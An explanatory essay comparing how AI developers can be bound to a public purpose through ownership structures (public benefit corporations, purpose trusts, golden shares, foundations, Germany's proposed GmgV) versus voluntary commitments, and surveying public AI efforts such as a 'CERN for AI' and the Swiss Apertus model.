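# Steward-Owned and Public AI Organisations: Does Binding Structure Work Better Than Voluntary Commitments?

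## How an AI company can be owned and bound to a purpose

Private companies build most of the world's leading AI systems. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe their mission as benefiting humanity. Their legal structures differ. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, added a business arm that capped investors' profits, and in 2025 turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with a trust alongside it.

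A mission statement is easy to publish, but people who want AI developers to serve the public disagree about what would make a company follow it. Some look to structural governance, meaning rules about ownership, votes and board appointments that a company's managers cannot change on their own. Others rely on voluntary commitments, which are promises about conduct that a company can withdraw or rewrite without anyone else's consent. A third group expects little from either and wants legislation. Comparing these approaches requires some knowledge of company law. Delaware's matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in that US state.

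### Shares, directors and the charter

A share is a bundle of rights. Common stock, the ordinary kind, gives its holder a vote and a limited claim on profit. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, dividends depend on profits and on the board's decision, and if the company fails, common shareholders are paid only after creditors and preferred shareholders. A company can separate voting rights from financial rights. One vote per share is only the default in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, and founders often depart from it. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* (2026), describes SpaceX's plan to give Elon Musk and other insiders shares with ten times the normal voting power, which secures Musk a clear majority of votes. A company can use the same technique to protect a mission by issuing shares with votes and almost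 no financial rights to a steward, a person or body that holds control for the organisation's purpose and not for personal gain.

Directors run a corporation, and shareholders' main power is to choose them. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, and Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, identified that provision as the source of the state's "board-centric" model. By default, shareholders elect directors every year, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without cause. However, the charter may let a single class of shares elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. This exception matters a great deal for mission-driven companies because it allows a body with a negligible financial stake to hold the power to appoint most of a board.

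Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with loyalty and care in someone else's interest. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, they owe these duties to the company and its stockholders. UK law is similar. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) describe a duty to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole, while having regard to matters such as employees' interests and the company's effect on the community. The solicitor Hayleigh Southgate explains in *Company law and corporate governance* that directors owe this duty to the company, which also holds the right to sue. Employees and neighbours therefore cannot enforce this duty themselves, even though directors must consider their interests.

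The duty constrains directors most when someone offers to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it so far exceeded their advisers' valuation.

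The charter is a company's founding document (the certificate of incorporation in Delaware, the articles of association in the UK). It sets out the company's purposes, classes of shares and any special voting rights. H2O's *DGCL Sec. 242*, part of an online law casebook, compares it to a constitution and warns that it is not a "forever" contract. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* subchapter, only the board can propose changes to the charter, including to the company's purposes, and holders of a majority of the outstanding stock must then approve them.

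Founders who want stronger protection have two options. They can set a higher voting threshold, which only a vote of the same size can later repeal. Or they can attach a right to a special class of shares, because an amendment that would harm the rights of one class needs that class's approval. A golden share, which has little or no economic value but carries a veto over named decisions such as a sale, can rely on this second protection.

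### Eight legal forms

The directors of an ordinary corporation may pursue a public mission if they think it is good for the company, but nobody outside the company can require them to.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders and may not pay any surplus it earns to the people who control it. OpenAI's 2015 charter said that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person", as quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. In one respect, a nonprofit's rules are easier to change than a business's, because a majority of a Delaware nonprofit's board can amend the charter unless the charter also requires the consent of the organisation's membership. The state attorney general, who oversees charities, provides an outside check. OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation went ahead under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according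 to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* (2026).

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with shareholders and a stated public benefit in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. This lets directors in Twitter's position weigh more than the price, but it does not require them to refuse the offer. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. They owe no duty to the people the stated benefit is supposed to help. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less,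 can sue over how directors balance these interests. Shareholders in an ordinary corporation can sue on its behalf without a minimum holding, as H2O notes.

The reporting requirement is also light. Delaware's statute requires only a statement to stockholders every two years and lets each company decide whether to publish it, although The Conversation describes an annual report to shareholders and the public. PBC status is not hard to drop, either. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required the approval of two-thirds of a company's voting stock to become a PBC. The current subchapter has no such rule, so a company can adopt or drop the status by an ordinary majority vote. Still, the form is not empty. Kickstarter, the crowdfunding company, adopted it in 2015, and *Beyond Statements*, by the advocacy group Roosevelt Forward, reports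 that the obligation has since outlasted changes of leadership and a decade of market pressure.

In the UK, a company limited by guarantee has no shareholders and need not be a charity. The *Companies Act 2006* forbids it from having share capital, and its members instead promise to contribute a set amount if it is wound up. Company Law Club's *What is a company limited by guarantee* explains that members control the company much as shareholders would, but hold nothing they can sell. It also warns that no law stops such a company from distributing its profits, although its articles commonly restrict this. This type of company therefore has no built-in asset lock, which is a rule against paying an organisation's wealth out to its owners or members, even on sale or closure.

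Adrian Tate and Christian Stadler proposed this form for AI developers in a piece for Warwick Business School, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman in 2023. They argued that an investor has no direct way to take over a company without shareholders, so the weak point is the choice of members. They cited the health insurer Bupa and the software group n2 as proof that such companies can compete commercially. Tate has an interest in the second example because he runs NAG, and n2 owns NAG's best-known software.

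In a trust, trustees hold property under a trust deed, the document that states the trust's purpose, the trustees' powers and how these can change. Most trusts benefit named people, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust instead serves a stated purpose, such as holding a company's voting shares and using them for the company's mission. The Oregon State Bar (2025) presents purpose trusts as a tool for steward-ownership, in which control stays with people or bodies bound to the organisation's purpose and nobody can buy it for profit. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, somebody else has to police the trustees. Under the Delaware statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, an "enforcer" named in the deed or appointed by a court does this. A member of the public with only a general interest in the purpose cannot ordinarily ask the court to appoint one.

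Denmark and Germany have a long tradition of industrial foundations. These are self-owning bodies that have no shareholders or members and control ordinary companies. The foundation's board votes the company's shares, often picks its own successors, and answers to a public supervisor.

A cooperative belongs to its members, such as its workers or customers, who usually have one vote each regardless of how much capital they put in. Statutes often tailor the form to a trade. For example, according to the National Agricultural Law Center, an agricultural cooperative in Delaware needs at least five founders and must state which class of services it will perform. A state-owned body may be a government department, a public corporation with its own statute, or an ordinary company whose shares a government holds. The law or charter governing it determines what it must do and how far ministers can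 interfere.

Three questions distinguish these structures better than their names do: who chooses the directors, who can change the rules, and who can go to court if the people in charge ignore the purpose. The answers below are the usual ones, but a charter or deed can change many of them.

| Form | Who chooses the directors | Who can change the rules | Who can go to court over the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
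| Ordinary corporation | Shareholders | The board and a majority of shareholders together | Shareholders, for the company's sake; there is usually no public purpose to enforce |
| Nonprofit corporation | Voting members, or the existing board if there are none | The board, with members' consent if the charter requires it | The state attorney general; sometimes members or directors |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, or a class of shares with special rights | The board and a majority of shareholders together | Shareholders above the minimum holding |
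| Company limited by guarantee | Members | Members, by special resolution | The company itself; members in limited cases |
| Purpose trust | Whoever the deed names chooses the trustees | Founder, trustees and enforcer unanimously, unless the deed forbids it; otherwise a court | The enforcer |
| Industrial foundation | The foundation's board, which often renews itself | The foundation's board, with official approval | The public supervisor |
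| Cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each | Members | Members |
| State-owned body | Ministers or another public authority | The legislature, or the government as owner | Depends on the founding law; often people directly affected |

### From a promise to a locked rule

Structural and voluntary governance differ in degree. Published promises bind a company least. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the words had no legal force, as Boston 25 News notes. Management can rewrite such a promise whenever it is willing to accept the embarrassment. A board policy is a little firmer because the chief executive has to persuade the directors to change it, but the directors can repeal it at their next meeting. A frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to tests and safeguards, counts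 as a promise if management can revise it alone and as a board policy if the directors must approve changes.

The bylaws, the company's internal rules of procedure, come next. Stockholders can change them and, according to H2O's *DGCL Sec. 109*, most charters give the board that power too, so a bylaw may constrain directors no more than their own policies do. A charter clause does constrain them more, because both the board and the shareholders must agree to remove it. According to the accountancy body ACCA, UK companies can go further by entrenching particular articles, so that the special resolution normally used to change them is not enough.

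A trust deed can be tighter still, but only if it expressly rules out changes by consent. The Delaware Code's *General Provisions* on trusts allow such changes by default, and also let a court redirect a purpose trust when its purpose becomes unlawful or it would otherwise serve no purpose at all. Under the Code's *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2025), a living founder and everyone serving as trustee or enforcer can agree in writing to alter even a material purpose without going to court, even if the trust is called irrevocable.

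The same legal instrument can also be strong in one company and weak in another, depending on how independent the people who can change it are from the people it restrains. If the chief executive holds most of the votes, and so can replace the board, a charter clause protects the public about as well as the chief executive's promise. The same clause is hard to change if the votes are spread among thousands of investors or an independent steward holds a veto.

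A rule can also be hard to change without requiring much. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and experts told Boston 25 News that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that. A published promise to run a particular test before releasing a model is far easier to withdraw, but outsiders can at least see whether the company kept it.

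Advocates of steward-ownership want a company's purpose built into how it is controlled, so that no new investor, buyer or chief executive can remove it. Supporters of public and cooperative ownership think private stewards, however well meaning, should not hold that control, and would give it to governments, users or workers. Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that developers understand the technology best and can revise their own rules as quickly as it changes. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the leading companies as already creating a national system of self-government. A fourth camp holds that only outside law can bind a developer, and can cite Lévesque's finding that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, despite their different structures, resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money.

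## The case for building the purpose into ownership

People who want a company's purpose built into its ownership usually worry about how changing circumstances affect even sincere executives. A founder may promise to put safety ahead of sales, but ten years later the investors, rivals and colleagues may all be different. New investors may have paid more for their shares and need a higher return. A competitor may be selling the product that the founder held back. When the founder retires, the successor inherits a promise that somebody else made.

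*Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) illustrates the pattern with Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods. Etsy started in 2005 with a social mission, took tens of millions of dollars from venture capital funds and listed its shares in 2015, when its leaders insisted that the mission would survive. Two years later, after investors complained about poor sales growth, the board fired the long-serving chief executive and hired a former eBay executive. Etsy disbanded the team that looked after its mission. It also gave up its B Corp certification, a private rating of companies' social performance, because keeping it would have meant becoming a benefit corporation. By September 2021 the share price had risen by more than 2,100% under the new chief executive, against 87% for the S&P 500 index. The shareholders whose complaints led to these changes therefore gained from them.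 They had some reason to complain, since the share price had fallen steeply after the listing and Etsy could not have pursued its mission if it had failed.

Economists would call this a problem of credible commitment. A promise is credible if the person making it will still want to keep it when the time comes, or will have no choice. Suppose that breaking a promise would bring the people in control a gain of G and cost them C in lost customers, staff and reputation. They have a financial reason to keep the promise only while C is larger than G. Publishing a commitment raises C, because outsiders will notice a breach. It does not reduce G, which tends to grow with the company. The better an AI developer's models sell, the more its owners lose from each month of extra safety testing. Advocates of steward-ownership want to shrink G by giving the votes to people who have no claim on the profits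 and so would gain little from dropping the purpose. Those entitled to the profits may still want to drop it, but they have no votes.

Eric Ries, who wrote the start-up manual *The Lean Startup*, brought this argument to a wide business readership with his book *Incorruptible* (May 2026). In a Fortune extract, *I wrote the playbook that built Big Tech* (2026), Ries admits that he misjudged the consequences of his earlier advice. According to Porchlight Books' summary, *Incorruptible* argues that companies with strong ideals drift towards short-term thinking more because of how they are structured than because of anyone's ethics. *Mission control*, Currie's interview with Ries for an accountants' magazine, links the drift to outside investment. One reader's review of *Incorruptible* mentions Boeing, Johnson & Johnson and Whole Foods as companies that lost their way.

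Stories of decline illustrate the danger, but they cannot show how often companies with a protected purpose decline too. One of Ries's remedies also fits poorly with the diagnosis. According to New Books Network's *Eric Ries, "Incorruptible"* (2026), Ries wants all directors to swear an oath to the mission, like the Hippocratic oath for doctors. An oath may strengthen a director's conscience, but it does not change who holds the votes or who gains financially.

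Mark Goyder, who founded the British think tank Tomorrow's Company, applies the argument to AI in *In the age of AI, ownership matters even more*. He writes that Anthropic could refuse to give way in a dispute with the US government because it had made itself a public benefit corporation (PBC). This overstates what the PBC form does. An ordinary company's directors can also reject a customer's terms if they judge that best for the business, and a PBC's shareholders can replace directors whose stand they dislike. The case for structure is stronger for designs that take the vote on directors away from investors.

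### The two principles

The Purpose Foundation, a Swiss body, coined the term "steward-ownership" in 2015. Its handbook, *Steward Ownership*, sums up the idea in two principles. The first, self-determination, keeps control with people connected to the company and its mission. The second is that profits serve the purpose. The company can reinvest its profits, pay for its financing or give money to charity. The people in control can draw a market-rate salary but cannot take the company's wealth for themselves.

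Steward-ownership requires a particular ownership structure, unlike the "stewardship" that governments ask of pension funds and other large investors. Investor stewardship usually refers to what shareholders choose to do, and the company they hold may be entirely profit-oriented (Cools and Bueken, *Steward Ownership*, 2025).

Thomas finds the second principle "more rhetorical than effectual", since ordinary corporations also reinvest profits, repay investors and donate to charity. The criticism is fair if the principle is only a statement of attitude. It applies less to a company with a binding asset lock, because its stewards cannot pay themselves a dividend or sell, as an ordinary corporation's controlling shareholders can. Impact Terms' *Steward Ownership*, a guide for investors, describes the lock as covering the proceeds of a sale as well as annual profits. This matters because an owner's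 largest payment often comes from selling the company.

### Designs, and what each leaves for investors

The golden share design uses only ordinary company law. Thomas examined the charters of the first two US companies to adopt it, the clothing manufacturer Ziel and the art marketplace Creative Action Network. Both are Delaware PBCs that divide their stock into several classes:

- Founders, staff and other insiders hold the voting shares. These generally earn nothing, and holders who leave must sell them back to the company at their nominal value.
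- Staff can also receive non-voting shares with limited dividends, for example up to 10% of the company's profits.
- Investors hold preferred shares. They have no ordinary vote, but their consent may be necessary for exceptional steps such as a merger.
- A foundation holds the golden share. It can veto a sale, a change to the stated public benefit, or any move to give votes to outsiders or profits to the voting shares.

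The Purpose Foundation describes a variant of steward ownership in which the stewards hold 99% of the votes and a foundation holds the other 1% and can veto changes to the articles. The people who decide how the foundation uses its veto must not be able to benefit from the decision.

Preferred shares of this kind can still be profitable. In Thomas's illustration, the company offers after five years to buy back each share at five times its original price, and sets aside 30% of its after-tax earnings for the purchases. The multiple caps the investor's gain, but a very high cap does little to restrain investors. OpenAI's earlier structure capped returns at 100 times the investment, according to Warwick Business School, so an investor who put in $1 billion would have kept a normal shareholder's interest in growth until the payout reached $100 billion.

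A single foundation can also own a company outright, holding both the votes and the claim on profits. Carl Zeiss founded his optics company in 1846, and a foundation took it over after he died in 1888 and still owns it. Investors can lend to a company owned this way but cannot buy shares in it. Denmark has a looser version in which the foundation keeps control and the public can buy shares on the stock exchange. Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, works this way. Its outside shareholders have no cap on their returns, but they cannot outvote the foundation.

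In September 2022, the outdoor clothing company Patagonia announced that a specially designed trust and a nonprofit would own and oversee the business (Lu, 2024, *Set It in Stone*). The trust holds the votes and the nonprofit holds the economic rights. If a buyer appeared, the trustees would decide whether to sell, but the proceeds would go to the nonprofit. Bosch, the German engineering group, has a similar division. Neither company has outside investors, as Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Patagonia therefore shows that owners who are willing to give up a fortune can lock in a company's purpose, but it offers little guidance for companies that must also satisfy investors who expect a return.

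A perpetual purpose trust has no end date. Thomas lists the Organically Grown Company as a US example. Such a trust needs only the voting shares to keep control, so the company can sell non-voting shares, with or without a cap, to investors. Investors can lend to a company limited by guarantee or contract for a portion of its revenue, but they cannot own any part of it. Tate and Stadler suggest in their Warwick piece that such a company should protect the choice of members by admitting only people with experience of governance or a record of community work. That is a sensible test of competence, but it leaves open who applies it.

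### A takeover offer, followed through three companies

An invented example illustrates how much difference these arrangements make. Lantern is an AI developer that has raised $1 billion from investors, earns $500 million a year after tax and is worth $10 billion. A larger rival offers $15 billion in cash to buy the company and plans to close its safety-testing department.

The first two versions of Lantern have 100 million voting shares, worth $100 each before the offer. Investors own 70 million, and the founders and staff own 30 million. The rival is offering $150 a share. In the third version, a group of senior staff acts as stewards and holds all the ordinary votes. Investors have non-voting shares that the company must eventually buy back at five times their original price, or $5 billion in total. A foundation holds a golden share, and an asset lock covers everything left over.

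| If the sale goes through | Ordinary corporation | PBC | Golden share and asset lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | The board and a majority of shares | The board and a majority of shares | The board, the stewards and the foundation |
| Investors receive | $10.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Founders and staff receive | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | Nothing |
| Stays locked to the purpose | Nothing | Nothing | $10 billion |

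In the ordinary corporation, the sale makes investors $3.5 billion richer. Even if the founders and staff, who would gain $1.5 billion, all voted against it, they would lose by 70 million votes to 30 million. The directors could refuse to put the offer to a vote, but they would risk a lawsuit, and the investors have enough votes to replace them. Thomas cites the view that takeover defences will not stop a determined bidder if the shareholders want to sell.

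The PBC's directors have more freedom. They could lawfully reject the offer, or recommend a second bidder who would pay $140 a share and keep the testing department. Taking the lower bid would cost shareholders $1 billion, $700 million of it from the investors. But the investors hold 70% of the votes, so they can reject the $140 deal and elect directors who prefer the rival's $150. Once the rival owns every share, it can install its own board and drop the PBC status. PBC status therefore gives directors time and legal protection, but it saves the testing department only if enough shareholders want to keep it.

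In the third company, the investors cannot force a sale, even if they negotiated a right to block one. The stewards would have to approve it, the foundation could veto it, and neither would receive any of the price. The investors would get $5 billion whether the rival paid $10 billion or $15 billion, and the whole premium would go to the locked purpose.

The investors would still want the sale. If Lantern sets aside 30% of its earnings, or $150 million a year, to buy back their shares, paying them $5 billion would take 33 years at constant earnings, whereas the rival would pay them at once. The investors might therefore refuse to fund Lantern again unless the stewards cooperated. The rival could also tempt the stewards with very well-paid jobs, which an asset lock on Lantern's own money would not cover. Blocking the sale would then depend on the foundation's veto. A golden share without a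 lock would have the opposite weakness, because investors with billions of dollars at stake would have a strong incentive to keep pressing the foundation until it gave in. Thomas lists this dependence on the golden shareholder among the model's limitations.

### Germany's proposed company with bound assets

Founders have to build most of these designs from parts of company law written for other purposes. Triodos Bank's *Characteristics of steward-ownership* notes that EU countries have no dedicated legal form. In Germany, shareholders who adopt an asset lock can later vote to remove it, according to taz's *Neue Unternehmensform*. Some companies give a foundation a golden share to prevent this, but that is expensive and leaves some legal uncertainty.

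In their coalition agreement, Germany's governing parties promised a solution called the Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen (GmgV), or company with bound assets. The justice and finance ministries set out their plan in *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (February 2026). A GmgV would have members instead of shareholders, and they could not sell or bequeath their membership. Each member would usually have one vote, although a founder could keep extra votes or a veto. The company could never pay out its profits or remove the lock on its assets. It could not convert into another German legal form, and could convert into a foreign EU form only if that form had a comparable lock. Departing members would get back at most what they had put in. If the company closed, any surplus would go to another GmgV or to the state. Cooperative auditing associations, which already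 inspect Germany's cooperatives, would check that each company followed these rules.

The framework would also ban indirect payouts. Executives could not receive performance bonuses, and the company could not raise money through loans or other contracts whose returns depend on its success. The ministries reason that nobody involved in a decision should have a personal stake in profit. As it stands, the ban would probably rule out investments like Ziel's preferred shares, which the company repays out of earnings.

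Green members of parliament support the new form but oppose this restriction. Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues (2026) argue in their July motion, *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen*, that keeping votes separate from profits protects the lock well enough, and that start-ups need risk capital. They would also allow performance pay. The Greens have the stronger argument on investment, because a financier without a vote cannot decide anything, though one who controls the next round of funding can still apply pressure. Their case for performance pay is weaker, because a bonus tied to profit gives the person running the company the incentive that the lock is supposed to remove.

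The two sides also disagree about tax. When a family company passes to the next generation, the family pays inheritance tax, but nobody inherits a GmgV. Haufe's *Rahmenkonzept zur Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen (GmgV)* explains that the ministries therefore want a periodic substitute tax, like the one family foundations already pay every 30 years. Beck and colleagues object that members gain nothing taxable, because they can neither inherit nor withdraw the wealth. They also cite a 2021 poll of 417 mid-sized family businesses, in which 72% favoured a new legal form of this kind and 42% could imagine using it themselves. The second figure probably overstates demand, because it is much easier to imagine using the form than to give up the right to sell.

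Progress has been slow. The government as a whole had not agreed to the plan when the ministers presented it, as dpa-AFX's *SPD-Minister schlagen neue Form von Unternehmen vor* reported. In July the Greens were still asking for a bill. A bill to modernise cooperative law reached parliament in October, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Regierung plant Modernisierung des Genossenschaftsrechts* (2026), but that is a separate reform. In early November the press release *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026) still described the GmgV as a framework concept.

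### Who watches the stewards?

Taking the profit away from the people in control removes their financial incentive to make sure the company is well run. Shareholders in an ordinary company lose money if its managers are lazy, extravagant or incompetent, so they have a reason to watch the managers and replace bad ones. The board of a self-owning foundation loses no money if the company is badly run, and no outsider can vote it out. Conventional economic theory, from Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen's work in 1983 onwards, predicts that companies under such boards will be badly run. The same worry applies to the company's purpose, since stewards who ignore it lose no money either.

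Fried and Reiter describe mission guardians as "agents without principals". A company can reward managers for raising profits, but benefiting society is too open-ended a goal to base pay on. Critics usually conclude that guardians will do too little and give way to investors, founders and staff who own shares. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, hurting both investors and the guardians' own cause.

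Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about twenty years. Then, in July 2021, the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, decided over Unilever's objections to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its agreement with its Israeli licensee. Unilever then faced boycotts and lawsuits, and several US states sold its securities. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel permanently. Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 in the same category.

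Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, as Fried and Reiter partly concede. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Advocates of steward-ownership draw a different lesson from Ben & Jerry's. The Purpose Foundation's handbook includes an interview with Ben Cohen, one of the company's founders, who wishes he had known about steward-ownership before the sale to Unilever. The directors had authority over the mission, but a profit-seeking parent owned the company and ran its business, and it used those powers to bypass the directors. Ben & Jerry's is therefore better evidence against dividing control between guardians and investors than against giving stewards full control. However, most AI developers need outside capital, so they may find it hard to avoid some division of control.

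Advocates answer the missing-monitor objection with evidence as well as theory. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Henry Hansmann of Yale and Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School found that foundation-owned companies performed better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers. They suggest that a distant board becomes a "virtual owner" because managers have to present information and decisions to it much as they would to outside investors. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, argue instead that a shared purpose can itself achieve much of what economists expect from shareholder control. The Hedgehog Review's *There Are Alternatives* argues that the success of Denmark's foundation-owned companies should take precedence over theory.

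The finding about distance supports keeping a company's executives off the board that oversees them. It is weaker evidence on whether stewards will protect a mission that costs money. A board that behaves like a profit-seeking owner will catch waste and poor management, but may be no more willing than investors to delay a profitable product. Hwang and Lund's explanation fits that problem better, but it depends on the people in charge continuing to believe in the purpose, and the argument for steward-ownership began from the fear that they might not. Outside checks, such as a foundation's public supervisor or a purpose trust's enforcer, help somewhat.

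Thomas argues that the golden share model stops investors from diverting a company but doesn't make managers pursue the mission, and that managers may use their secure position to enrich themselves. As a more direct remedy, he would write measurable targets for the company's social impact into its charter and give investors the power to steer the company back if managers missed them. This gives investors a reason to monitor managers, and the targets would be easier to check than a general duty to benefit the public. The approach works best where a company's benefits are easy to count. An AI developer could set a target for completed safety tests, but the number of tests is weak evidence of whether its models are safe, and investors who want control might welcome a missed target.

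The other objection is that a purpose can outlive its usefulness. In *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), the Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German bar association, raises the concern that the GmgV's perpetual guarantee is dangerous and that its lock would keep companies from the owners who could run them best. Eilfort's *„Verantwortungseigentum“* (2026), written for a market-liberal foundation, also warns of rigidity. Golden shares can be rigid too. The Purpose Foundation's charter obliges it to veto any attempted sale of a company whose golden share it holds, which would seem to include a sale that served the company's mission.

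Beck and colleagues answer that the GmgV binds a company's wealth but leaves its aims open, so that the company can change its business as the world changes. That works well for a family manufacturer looking for a successor, but it does not help people who want to tie an AI developer to a particular public purpose, because a company can keep all its profits and still build whatever it likes. A purpose as broad as benefiting humanity will not go out of date, but it leaves the stewards wide leeway. More specific duties leave them less, but someone must be able to revise those duties as the technology changes, and whoever can revise them can also weaken them. Anthropic gave its investors a different power, by letting a large enough majority of stockholders dismiss its guardians. Fried and Reiter think this makes a repeat of Ben & Jerry's less likely but makes the guardians more likely to do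 too little.

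## The case for public and cooperative ownership

A steward who cannot profit from a company still makes decisions for other people. If Lantern's stewards and foundation approved the rival's takeover, the people affected by its models could do nothing, because they did not choose the stewards and cannot remove them. Supporters of public and cooperative ownership object to this even when the stewards are honest and well informed. They argue that expertise helps someone estimate how dangerous a model is, but does not entitle them to decide how much danger everyone else should accept or whose needs a model should serve first.

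Some supporters add that the public has already done much of the work behind AI. The Public AI Network's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) argues that societies can create the AI that shapes their lives instead of only consuming it. Civic Tech Field Guide's summary, *Public AI White Paper*, traces AI's algorithms to decades of public research, and its training material to vast numbers of interviews, articles and books. This history supports a public claim to some of the benefits, but it is a weaker argument for public control, since public research also lies behind many medicines and few people think voters should run drug companies. The argument about consent is stronger because it would hold even if a company had invented everything itself.

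The case for public and cooperative ownership leaves open who should vote. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients to see first. If a users' cooperative owned the system, the hospital would have a vote but its patients would not. If the state owned it, the patients would have a say as citizens, but only through elections in which AI was one of dozens of issues.

### What public AI would include

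Public AI means AI models, computing power or services that public bodies provide or that people hold in common. Its advocates disagree about how much must be publicly owned. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), a US university policy centre, wants the public to own and operate some layers of the industry, such as cloud computing, data and model development, and wants government to regulate private developers like utilities. Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* (2025), commissioned by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, calls for transparent governance, public accountability, fair access to data and models, and a focus on public purposes. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has also campaigned for public AI. In Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), B Cavello of the Aspen Institute says that accountability should cover the capabilities people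 want built as well as the harms they want to prevent.

A private company could meet several of Open Future's conditions by publishing its models and explaining its decisions, and still give the public no vote. Government ownership does not guarantee a vote either. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) examines public AI efforts by nine governments, including those of China and the United Arab Emirates. Citizens of those two countries do not choose their rulers in competitive elections, so the state can own a model without answering to the public for it.

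The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) explains why it can be hard to win support for public AI. Governments usually build infrastructure where private companies have left a gap, but public AI would be more like building a second railway network beside the first. Cavello argues that a public alternative would stop the big companies from being the only players. It would put little pressure on them, though, unless it was good enough for people to use.

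### Public computing and a CERN for AI

Training a large model takes so much computing power that whoever supplies it can set conditions. In *European Public AI Policy Brief*, Tarkowski and Sieker call for Europe to build its own computing capacity and use it to support open-source AI. The EU has begun to do something similar, launching a competition in February 2026 to fund one project to train a frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). According to FCT, Portugal's science funding agency, the winner would get a year's use of up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputing programme.

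The European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, which plans an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. Europeans should therefore be able to use and adapt the model, but supplying the computing power does not by itself give them a vote in the company leading the work.

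A more ambitious proposal would create an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, which its member states govern through a council in which each has one vote. The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI" that would make trustworthy AI its core mission and pursue several lines of research at once, with a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. *Building CERN for AI*, the think tank's later blueprint, starts instead from the model of the US research agencies known as ARPAs, which give individual programme managers wide freedom. That freedom would probably speed up decisions, but it would also give member governments less control over them, and voters would already have only indirect control through those governments.

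Supporters have not settled what the laboratory would do. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five different concepts and finds no consistent view of its form, function or purpose. The choice affects governance. A laboratory that studies safety could share its results with everyone, but one that builds the most capable models might have to keep them secret, which would make it much harder for outsiders to hold its managers to account.

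### Apertus, a Swiss public model

The Apertus model comes from two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which trained it on the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. Many developers of "open" models publish only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the Swiss team also published the architecture, training data and training recipes. Researchers can therefore check what went into the model as well as use it.

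The project was still active in 2026. On 24 July, the team released Apertus 1.5, which can understand images and audio and reasons better than the earlier version (CSCS, 2026). Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) reports that it comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team has also made 16 smaller models for organisations with limited hardware. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a Basel news outlet, uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. Hack Apertus, a series of programming events based on the model, runs from October 2026 to May 2027.

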